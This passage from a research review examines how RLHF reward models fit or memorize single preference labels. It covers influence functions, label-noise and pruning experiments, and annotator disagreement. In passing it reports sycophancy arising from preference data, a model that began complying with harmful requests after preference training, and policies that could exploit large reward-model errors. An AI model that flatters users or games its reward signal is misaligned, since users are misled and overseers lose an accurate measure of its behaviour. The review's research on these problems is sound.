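Labelling errors are clearly more common among the pairs with the worst influence scores. But people agreed with the original label on 38 of the 100 worst pairs, so a developer who deleted all 100 would lose many good labels, quite possibly including unusual ones.

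Detection still worked with only 50 validation examples, which matters because expert labels are expensive. But it depended heavily on their source. When the researchers took the validation pairs from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the score for length fell to 0.62.

Reversing the labels that looked most harmful and retraining raised accuracy by up to 14% on the short-answer set and 16% on the less-flattering-answer set. When the researchers reversed 1.5 times as many labels as they had originally flipped, the model beat one trained on the original data. They suggest that this also corrected biases already in that data. They may be right, but a model that always preferred the shorter answer would score perfectly on the short-answer set, and accuracy fell slightly on pairs in which the longer answer had won.

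### Pruning preference data

If influence can find harmful labels, removing them should improve the reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tried this with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. To save compute, they gave the model only the summaries, without the source texts. They estimated each training pair's average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the pairs with the most harmful estimates and retrained the model.

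Removing the worst 10% raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but with 1,000 test pairs, this gain was not statistically significant. Removing 15% gave about the same accuracy as keeping all the data.

Gradient similarity is a simpler method than influence functions. It leaves out the Hessian and only checks whether a training pair and a validation pair push the parameters the same way. It did no better than random removal at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% of pairs it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% ranked by influence functions left accuracy at about 56%.

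Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that curvature matters more for harmful pairs, because those pairs contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data. I am cautious about that.

 The two methods largely agreed about which pairs were worst, so the difference in their results there could easily be noise.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that preference pairs with middling influence scores were better to train on than those with the highest scores. They trained two small policies directly on 5,000 preference pairs, split the pairs into thirds by influence on a validation set, and continued training on each third. The lowest third made the policy worse at ranking new pairs. The top third at first lowered the loss on new pairs and then raised it, because training widened the gaps on a few pairs and narrowed them on many others. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. They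 also found that a pair could help one model and harm another.

### Harm to a validation set is not memorization

These experiments estimated how a label affects predictions on other pairs. None measured self-influence, the label's effect on the prediction for its own pair, which is the effect relevant to memorization. A label can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, one of thousands of labels favouring longer answers may worsen predictions on a validation set of short answers without being memorized. A reward model may also memorize a lone label that affects no validation pair.

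Whether a label looks helpful or harmful can depend on the validation set. The label favouring the brief inheritance letter would probably look helpful when measured against Min and colleagues' short-answer set and harmful against a set in which longer answers won. Its self-influence would be the same in both cases.

A representative validation set wouldn't solve this. If letters of this kind make up one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 50 validation pairs has about a 0.5% chance of including one. Without one, the label's score would miss its benefit to similar letters and reflect only its side effects on unrelated prompts, where brevity may well be a fault. Pruning by influence could therefore remove correct labels because they are rare.

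Min and colleagues provide one indirect clue about memorization. They compared influence with other methods, including one that flags labels to which the trained reward model gives a low probability. If the model had mostly failed to fit the flipped labels, this method should have found them easily, but it scored only 0.62 and 0.59. After four passes, the model had apparently fitted many of the flipped labels about as well as the others. It could have done so by memorizing them or by learning a general preference for length or flattery, and the experiment doesn't show which.

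### How well influence matches retraining

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. A neural network's loss does not have this shape, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that for neural networks, influence functions instead approximate the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this describes how the trained model would respond to a change in an example's weight while staying close to its present state. It does not directly predict the result of retraining from scratch without the example.

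Researchers test the estimates by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and checking how well the predicted effects rank the actual outcomes. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | the whole training run | 0.98 |
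| SOURCE | a few saved stages of training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | the final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Better approximations of the inverse raise the correlation. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged over several trained models. Correlations of this size are useful for finding patterns across many labels, but too weak to determine the effect of a single label.

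In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that retraining on identical data gives a different model each time, because of random choices such as the order of the examples. No method can predict that variation from the data. They therefore fix all the random choices and calculate the exact derivative of the final model's behaviour by working backwards through every training step. On a 2-billion-parameter language model, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the true results, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

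MAGIC would be awkward for measuring memorization across a dataset. Each backward run gives the influence of every training example on one chosen prediction. Self-influence concerns a different prediction for every pair, so measuring it for 15,000 pairs would take 15,000 backward runs. Retraining 25 models would take much less compute. MAGIC would suit a developer who wants to investigate a few suspicious labels.

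An exact derivative also underestimates the effect of removing a well-fitted label. If a lone label with its own parameter has reached a score gap of 6 by the time training stops, the derivative predicts that removing the label would lower the gap by about 1, but the gap would actually fall to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom would not have seen this error in their tests, because they removed random groups of examples and predicted the loss on separate test cases.

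### When the cause is rare, or everywhere

Influence estimates seem to get worse when the responsible examples are rare, the case that matters most here. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless training data and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models. They checked whether the example with the highest estimated influence on a harmful answer was one of the 20. On one of the models, DataInf succeeded 92.5% of the time when harmful examples made up half the data, 52.5% at a quarter, and 7.3% at 8%, about what guessing would give. Looking for training examples with similar internal representations succeeded about 97% of the time throughout.

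Min and colleagues' method builds on DataInf, so this result is a reason for caution about their method but does not refute it. They averaged influence over dozens or thousands of validation pairs, which should cancel some of the noise, and they were looking for a bias that hundreds of labels shared. Someone trying to trace a score to one rare label would have neither advantage.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues also found uneven results in *Under the Influence* (2026). They removed all the sentences with a particular grammatical pattern or fact from a language model's training data and retrained it to confirm that the model had learned the pattern or fact from them. They then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. The best figures ranged from 86% for one grammatical pattern to 30% for another, and were at most 35% for facts. Many of the other sentences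 were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a test of "the boy hurt himself". So an influential example that looks unrelated isn't necessarily an error, which makes individual results hard to check by eye.

Attribution sometimes fails because no small group of examples is responsible for the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removed the 10% or 25% of fine-tuning examples that various methods, including EK-FAC, identified as causing a behaviour. For most behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, this worked no better than removing examples at random, but it did work better for refusing harmful requests.

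Preference data show the same contrast. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a language model that began to comply with certain harmful requests after training on preference pairs. The researchers searched for pairs whose internal representations matched the change in behaviour, and filtering out 30,000 of them eliminated 63% of the change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports using the same method against sycophancy, or agreeing with users too readily. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it, which suggests that many pairs each contributed a little. If so, memorization of individual labels is a poor explanation for sycophancy, at least in that model.

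### The missing distribution

Nobody appears to have published the distribution of self-influence in a reward model. That distribution would show whether memorization is spread evenly over the labels or concentrated in a small group, and whether that group consists of rare prompts, unusual judgments or mistakes. Researchers have studied self-influence in other kinds of model. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* compares its distributions for majority and minority groups of bird images. Zheng and Jiang ranked text examples by self-influence and found that the rankings barely changed between training runs, with correlations of 0.98 or more, though the rankings could still be wrong if every run made the same error.

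Calculating self-influence would take little compute for anyone who already has the gradients. Min and colleagues' compressed gradients took hours to produce, but computing influence from them took seconds to minutes, and self-influence needs no validation set. It is harder to tell whether the results are accurate. Researchers could check this by computing self-influence for the pairs in Verhoeven and colleagues' study and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from the retrained models. The pairs to check first are those that the models rank correctly only after training on them, because self-influence is most likely to be too low for a lone label that the model has fitted well.

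## Label-noise experiments: what happens when wrong labels are fitted

Researchers use data attribution to look for wrong labels already in a dataset. They can also add wrong labels on purpose, so that they know exactly which ones are wrong, and measure how much worse the trained model gets.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that standard image classifiers could still fit nearly all of them, which they could do only by memorizing. Arpit and colleagues reported the same year that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize exceptions. A network may therefore fit wrong labels late in training, or not at all if training stops early.

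Reward models seem to follow the same order. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of about 8,700 training pairs. Its annotators rated how much better one answer was than the other on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. When they replaced every rating with a random one, five passes through the data barely improved the model's fit to its training labels. A model trained on the real ratings predicted the exact rating for 60% of training pairs and 30% of test pairs. By Feldman's result, that gap implies an average memorization of about 0.3, though much of this may be memorization of how strong a preference was rather than which answer won.

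### Why developers stop after one pass

Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost together during the first pass through Anthropic's data. In later passes, training accuracy kept rising, while validation accuracy stalled or fell a little. In one experiment, the standard reward model did best on validation data at around step 4,500. With about 153,000 training pairs in batches of 32, a pass takes about 4,800 steps, so the peak came just before training would have started repeating pairs.

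Recent open recipes differ in the number of passes over the training data. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, made one pass when they trained all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and two when they trained adapters on 2-billion-parameter models. Afsharrad and colleagues made eight passes over a much smaller dataset in their main experiments.

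Researchers often record training accuracy on each batch before the model trains on it. In the first pass, every pair is then new to the model when it is scored, so training accuracy measures the same thing as validation accuracy. The two curves can therefore match closely in that pass even if the model memorizes some labels.

Training for one pass limits how far a single label can move the model. A pattern shared by 10,000 pairs gets 10,000 updates, while the label on the inheritance letter gets one. This reduces the harm if the annotator clicked the wrong button, but also makes the model less likely to learn a correct exception.

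### Random errors

Afsharrad and colleagues also replaced only some of the ratings with random ones. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two standard tests of whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. A random rating falls on the wrong side of the seven-point scale three times in seven, and the second column is calculated from that rate.

| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
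|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Making half the ratings random therefore reverses only about a fifth of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties.

The figures appear to come from single runs, so I would not read much into differences of a few points. With 50% of the ratings random, more than half of the RewardBench drop came from the reasoning questions, where accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.619. With 75% random, accuracy on those questions was higher, at 0.724.

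The researchers also tried what they call a systematic shift, moving each rating up or down one level with equal probability. This lowered accuracy on RewardBench very little, and it stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they shifted every rating. But because the direction was random, the shifts mostly averaged out, and none could reverse a preference. Annotators who always exaggerate in the same direction, or who always favour the longer answer, would be a harder test.

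A drop in accuracy is also weak evidence that the model memorized the wrong labels, because random errors can lower accuracy without any memorization. They make the labels less informative, much as if the dataset had shrunk. If annotators are nearly evenly split on a kind of pair and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, 1,000 of those labels give about as much information about which answer people prefer as 360 clean ones. With 40% flipped, they give about as much as 40 clean ones.

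### Why errors cancel on common prompts only

If a share *p* of people prefer answer A, and each label has an independent chance ε of being flipped, the share of labels favouring A becomes

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p.$$

As long as ε is below one half, *p'* is on the same side of one half as *p*. With enough labels, a reward model still learns which answer people prefer, but with a smaller score gap. For example, if 90% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped, 74% of the labels favour A, and the best score gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

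With only a few labels, the wrong ones may outnumber the correct ones. The next table shows how often this would happen if everybody really preferred the same answer. The calculation is illustrative and treats the labels as votes on a single comparison.

| Labels on similar pairs | Majority wrong, 20% flipped | Majority wrong, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% |
| 11 | 1% | 25% |
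| 101 | practically never | 2% |

So the same error rate hardly affects study tips, which have thousands of labels, but makes a fifth of the singleton labels wrong. A reward model that fits all the singletons will learn the wrong preference for that fifth.

### When errors depend on the case

Real annotators make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. If most of them misjudge a certain kind of legal letter, collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong answer. The model then learns a wrong rule without memorizing any single label.

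Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated errors of this kind in *CleanRM*, using the predictions of a reward model trained on clean data to make some labels more likely to flip than others. Their reward models scored single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the scores explain. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than giving every answer the average score.

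| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all cases | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| A separate rate for each case | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a noise rate for each case helped on all three datasets. But according to the paper, these rates generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so the method also needs some clean labels, which made up 5% of the training data in this experiment. For a rare kind of prompt, the clean set will often contain nothing similar, so the estimate has to come from other kinds of prompts.

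The way the method uses its estimates is also awkward for lone labels. Translated to preference pairs with a single error rate ε, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{recorded label})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{opposite label})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over many labels, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels, which is why the method works on common cases, but with a lone label there is nothing to average over. The standard loss pushes less as the model fits a label, whereas the corrected loss's push never falls below ε/(1−2ε), which is 0.33 for an error rate of 20% and 2 for an error rate of 40%. So the higher the assumed error rate, the harder the method pushes the model to fit a lone label. This seems backwards, though early stopping and shared parameters would limit the damage.

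An earlier paper by much the same group, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), does nearly the opposite. Its method matches each recorded label to one of the model's predictions. A match is good if the two examples are similar in meaning and the label agrees with the prediction. The method then leaves the worst-matched labels out of training, removing a share equal to the estimated error rate. With 20% of labels flipped, this raised R² on HelpSteer from 0.087 to 0.308.

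The method assumes that examples with similar meanings should get similar scores. A wrong label among many correct neighbours is hard to match, so the method discards it. But the only close match for a correct label on an isolated example is the model's prediction for that same example. If the model scores the inheritance letter by a general preference for warmth, the annotator's choice looks like an error, and the method will probably discard it.

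Both papers describe uncorrected training as memorizing noise, but neither checked whether the model had fitted the flipped labels themselves. The results could also come from wrong labels making the general pattern harder to learn.

### Is 39% of Anthropic's data wrong?

The optimal-transport paper also estimates how noisy public datasets are, and reports that 38.97% of the samples in Anthropic's dataset are potentially noisy. The method uses the estimated share of errors to set how much data it discards.

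The estimate comes from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags a label when a classifier's prediction contradicts it strongly enough. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples, and the paper reports no human check of the flagged labels. Anthropic's dataset has only about 170,000 comparisons, so the researchers seem to have treated each answer as a separate sample, labelling chosen answers good and rejected ones bad. If so, many flags may not reflect annotation errors, because a chosen answer can still be poor, and a classifier that judges it alone may reasonably call it bad.

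The results for other datasets support the same conclusion. The estimates are between 1% and 6% for three datasets with ratings of individual answers. For two datasets that record comparisons, they are 39% (Anthropic's data) and 48% (SHP, which is based on Reddit votes). A classifier that couldn't tell chosen answers from rejected ones would contradict about half of the labels, so 48% may mostly show that the classifier was guessing.

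Other ways of checking Anthropic's labels give quite different numbers.

| Check | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab, used by Pan and colleagues | 39% | Labels that a classifier contradicts |
| Anthropic's researchers against crowd workers | 37% | Any disagreement |
| Ten reward models, trained by Wang and colleagues | about 25% | Training pairs that the models rank backwards on average |
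| People rejudging 100 random helpfulness pairs for Min and colleagues | 13%, plus 18% ties | Labels that the new judges reversed |

Only the last of these comes close to counting mistakes, and its sample is small. If Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers were equally accurate and erred independently, 37% disagreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time. The error rate would be lower if some of the disagreement came from people wanting different things. *CleanRM* illustrates noise with two replies that could appeal to different people, one practical and one empathetic, and treats the practical one as the true preference.

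### Flipping, smoothing and dropping labels

Wang and colleagues sorted Anthropic's training pairs by their average score gap across ten reward models, then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the lowest fifth did worse than chance on validation pairs, and models trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance. The researchers called the pairs in the lowest fifth incorrect and those in the next fifth ambiguous. When they flipped the labels in the lowest fifth, models trained on those pairs became much more accurate.

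The sorting guarantees part of this result, so it is weaker evidence that the labels were wrong than it seems. The lowest fifth contains the labels that contradict what the models learned from the rest of the data. Suppose a researcher collected every pair in which people sincerely preferred the shorter answer and trained a model on those alone. The model would learn that shorter is better and do badly on ordinary pairs. Flipping the labels would fix this, even though every label was correct.

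GPT-4 provides a more independent check. On validation pairs, its judgments matched 96% of the human labels in the group with the largest positive gaps, 54% in the group with gaps near zero, and 16% in the group with the most negative gaps. Many of the labels in the last group are probably mistakes. However, GPT-4 was also trained on human preferences, so it may miss the same exceptions as the reward models.

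The choice of test labels affects which method looks best. On the original human labels, the standard reward model was more accurate than models trained with flipped or softened labels. Those models did better overall on labels from GPT-4 and on pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard model had overfitted to noise. That is plausible, but it may also have learned some real preferences that GPT-4 doesn't share.

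Label smoothing is gentler than flipping. It trains the model as if each recorded choice had a small fixed probability α of being wrong:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d)\;-\;\alpha\log\sigma(-d).$$

With label smoothing, the loss on a comparison labeled only once is lowest at a reward gap of log((1−α)/α), or 2.2 for α = 0.1. Under the standard loss, the gap can grow without limit. The answer recorded as preferred still gets the higher reward. Unlike iterative data smoothing, label smoothing weakens all labels by the same amount and never reverses one.

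Smoothing has had mixed results in practice. Duan and colleagues compared it with standard training in four set-ups without added noise. The change on RewardBench ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 2.4, and the change on new pairs from the training source was at most 0.6 points in either direction.

Dropping suspicious pairs has done better on average accuracy. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) first sorted pairs by how the loss on each changed over several passes. They called a pair "robust" if its loss was low, "non-robust" if its loss was high and its accuracy low, and "ambiguous" if its loss fluctuated. Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the 70–80% of pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on those. Each pass also goes from easy pairs to hard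 ones.

The table gives average accuracy across five tests. The third row uses the same kind of correction as *CleanRM*, but with one error rate for all pairs.

| Training method | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.6% | 69.9% | 61.9% |
| Corrected loss | 74.1% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Two-model filtering | 76.9% | 74.2% | 68.2% |

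Filtering may account for less of the improvement than the method's name suggests. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped, standard training reached 64.4% on RewardBench. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard, without dropping any, raised this to 71.5%, and adding the two-model filter raised it to 74.4%. A single model that filtered pairs by its own loss reached only 67.6%, probably because it kept the pairs that matched its mistakes.

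The filter also removes correct labels. With 40% of labels flipped on another dataset, 83% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had flipped labels. Deleting that whole group would remove 83% of the flipped labels and about 11% of the correct ones. Those are the correct labels that the models predicted worst, so I expect rare exceptions to be over-represented among them.

Duan and colleagues' own method raises a similar concern. It builds each score from non-negative features and pushes the weights of most features towards zero. In their tests with 40% label noise, it beat standard training by up to 16.7%. But a feature that matters only for inheritance letters has only one label supporting it, so its weight may be one of the first pushed to zero.

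### What average accuracy hides

None of these studies reports results by how rare a prompt is, and an average over a benchmark can miss damage to rare cases. Suppose 5% of test pairs depend on lone labels that the model has fully fitted. Flipping a fifth of those labels would lower accuracy on these pairs by up to 20 points but lower the average by at most one point, less than many of the unexplained swings in Afsharrad and colleagues' results. RewardBench also has only about 3,000 pairs, so a kind of prompt that makes up one request in 10,000 probably won't appear in it.

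Accuracy also counts a narrow mistake and a confident one equally. On RewardBench, Afsharrad and colleagues' standard reward model preferred the wrong answer in 433 pairs, by 3.8 points on average and by as many as 20. Their own model, which learns from the strength of each preference, made 282 mistakes, with an average gap of 0.5 points. The smaller gap may come partly from the scale of its scores, because the method restrains the thresholds between rating levels. A policy could gain a lot from exploiting a 20-point error, even if such errors are too few to affect the average.

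Some studies divide their results in other ways. RM-Bench has a hard subset, in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, and an easy one, in which style favours the better answer. When Afsharrad and colleagues made half of the ratings random, overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points. It fell by 7.2 points on the hard pairs, from 0.418 to 0.346, and rose by 2.4 points on the easy pairs. One would expect this if noise made the model rely more on shortcuts. But hard-pair accuracy was back up to 0.405 when 75% of the ratings were random, so the pattern may not hold up in repeated runs.

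Wang and colleagues divided their validation pairs by strength of preference. Flipping or softening suspicious labels improved accuracy on ordinary pairs and reduced it on pairs with small or negative gaps. If the labels on those pairs are mistakes, the correction should lower accuracy there. If some are correct exceptions, as the brief inheritance letter might be, the correction has made the reward model worse on the cases where the annotator's label mattered most.

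## Whose judgment a rare label records: annotator disagreement and minority values

People who think carefully can still want different answers, so many preference labels can't be sorted into right and wrong the way label-noise experiments sort them. Many annotators label a common prompt, but the reward model's only label for a rare prompt comes from whichever annotator happened to be assigned the pair.

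### How many people judge each pair

In the best-known older datasets, usually only one person labeled each comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explains that OpenAI's researchers normally collected a single label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. OpenAI did the same to save money when it trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic's dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), also has one annotator per prompt.

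Some newer datasets have several annotators per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required three to five. MultiPref has four, two with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowd workers. But one label per pair is still common enough that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes keeping one of MultiPref's four labels at random to imitate typical practice. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, so outsiders can't check what the leading developers do.

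The table includes figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), as well as two smaller checks from *TaP* (2025) and *LegalRewardBench* (2026). Kappa measures agreement between annotators, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning they always agree. The version used here counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Dataset | Annotators per pair | Agreement |
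|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | usually 1 | 72% between annotators |
| InstructGPT | mostly 1 | 73% between annotators |
| Anthropic | 1 | 63% between annotators and researchers |
| MultiPref | 4 | kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3–5, at most 3 kept | kappa 0.89, after filtering |
| TaP | several, on 300 samples | nearly 80% |
| LegalRewardBench | extra check on 5% of 1,331 pairs | around 80% |

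An agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. A rate of 73% could mean that people split about 84 to 16 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. With one label per pair, a developer can't tell which pairs people disagree on.

Many pairs can also come from very few judgments. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, so one person's ranking for one prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled those pairs into the rest of the data, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

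A small group can also do most of the labelling. Roughly 20 crowd workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data, and InstructGPT used about 40 contractors. By contrast, more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions labelled the roughly 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference.

### A 70 to 30 split seen through one label

Suppose 70% of people would choose the brief inheritance letter, answer A, and 30% would choose the warm one, answer B. A randomly chosen annotator then has a 30% chance of picking the warm letter.

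If training then widens the score gap to 4, the reward model gives a 98% probability that people prefer the recorded choice. Seven times in ten that choice is the brief letter, and three times in ten it is the warm one. The correct prediction is 70% for the brief letter, which requires a score gap of about 0.85, so the model's prediction is wrong whichever letter was recorded.

This hurts the model's predictions even when the annotator sided with the majority. The model's average loss on new people's choices is then 1.22, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both letters 50% and 0.61 for one that predicts the true split. If the annotator sided with the minority, the loss is 2.82.

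More labels help in several ways:

| Labels on the pair | Majority picks the warm letter | All labels agree | Recorded split is within 10 points of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | never |
| 3 | 22% | 37% | 44% |
| 5 | 16% | 17% | 67% |

The second column of percentages matters most for memorization, because the standard loss limits the score gap only when labels conflict. With two votes for the brief letter and one for the warm one, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% probability of preferring the brief letter.

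But the developer has to train on all the labels. Many developers take a majority vote first, which turns a 2–1 split and a 3–0 split into the same training example. The reward model then again has only one label, which it can fit arbitrarily closely, though that label is now somewhat more likely to record the majority view.

In OpenAI's summarization data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If every label had matched the researchers independently 72% of the time, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The smaller gain is consistent with disagreement clustering on certain pairs, where three votes are not much better than one.

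### A slip, a taste or a value

Even if we knew exactly how annotators split, we couldn't tell why any of them chose the warm letter, because a mistake, a personal taste and a minority value all produce the same label.

Asking the same person again would help identify slips. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated their comparisons after three days chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. If each person had a fixed preference and recorded the wrong choice at random, 68% agreement would correspond to an error rate of about 20% each time.

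Ten people are too few to estimate that rate precisely, but it is a useful figure for the example. Suppose again that 70% of people prefer the brief letter and 30% the warm one, and that everyone slips 20% of the time. The warm letter then gets 38% of the labels, with 24 points from people who prefer it and 14 from people who slipped. A single label for the warm letter therefore has a 63% chance of being sincere. If the same annotator picks it again three days later, the chance rises to 87%. Compared with that repeat label, a second annotator's choice is better evidence of what other people prefer, but much weaker evidence of whether the first annotator meant their choice.

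In this calculation, labels for a smaller minority's preference are less likely to be sincere. If 5% of people truly prefer the warm letter, a label for it is sincere 17% of the time, and one repetition raises this only to 46%.

Telling a taste from a value takes evidence beyond the label, such as the person's choices on related prompts or a stated reason. In Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing, but a standard reward model never receives those explanations. The public Anthropic dataset doesn't identify which annotator gave which label, so nobody can check whether an odd choice fits that person's other choices.

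Statisticians have a common way to allow for differences between annotators, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, describes. It gives each annotator $k$ a reliability $b_k$:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(b_k\,(r_A - r_B)\big).$$

A reliable annotator has a high $b_k$ and nearly always picks the answer with the higher score, while an annotator with $b_k = 0$ picks at random. The review notes that one number per person, fixed across all contexts, captures only part of the variation. A more specific problem for minority values is that, as long as $b_k$ is positive, the formula can describe someone who often picks the warm letter as careless, but not as someone who prefers it.

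Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that many labels record a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In their analysis of two datasets, dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so the errors don't simply cancel out, and the verdicts moved more than one would expect from random error.

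### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators picked different winners on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements where every annotator had at most a slight preference. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement, then classified 50 new contested pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause. The most common were these:

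| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word one.

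Their evidence makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the texts, and a difference in length doesn't show that the annotator cared about length. A tired annotator might pick the longer answer because it looks thorough. The consistency test above suggests that many individual choices would change on a second look, even where tastes reasonably differ.

Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed 62% of the time when they had to pick the better answer overall. They agreed 69% of the time when asked only about helpfulness and 67% when asked only about safety. An unusual label may therefore come from an annotator who judges helpfulness and safety much as others do but weighs them differently.

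Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's score gap reveals that a pair is contested. They trained 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. Models that captured disagreement would give contested pairs smaller gaps than agreed ones, but ranking pairs by gap size identified the contested ones slightly worse than guessing. Two much larger public reward models did no better.

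Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote didn't fix this. It made the model less confident on MultiPref pairs with high agreement, lowering the average predicted probability from 0.79 to 0.67, but the model didn't learn to identify the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

These were new pairs, so memorization of their labels can't explain the result. The models were applying general rules, such as a preference for detail, to cases where people differ. Overextending a general rule can produce the same misplaced confidence as memorizing a lone label, so preventing memorization doesn't fully solve the problem.

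### Predicting a spread of scores

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) starts from "hidden context", which is anything, such as the annotator's identity, that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the model's input.

They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. As an invented example, suppose that including this information is a 1-point inconvenience for 80% of users and a 10-point benefit for the other 20%. The average net benefit is 1.2 points, but answers that include the information lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them lower.

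Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on every pair of answers, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating another. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice mattered.

The theorem describes common prompts, where the majority outvotes a minority. But if the only annotator to see a rare question about the Pell Grant is a low-income student, that student's label decides which answer scores higher. Minority values, like labeling mistakes, may therefore be most likely to influence a reward model where it memorizes single labels.

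Their method gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and trains on

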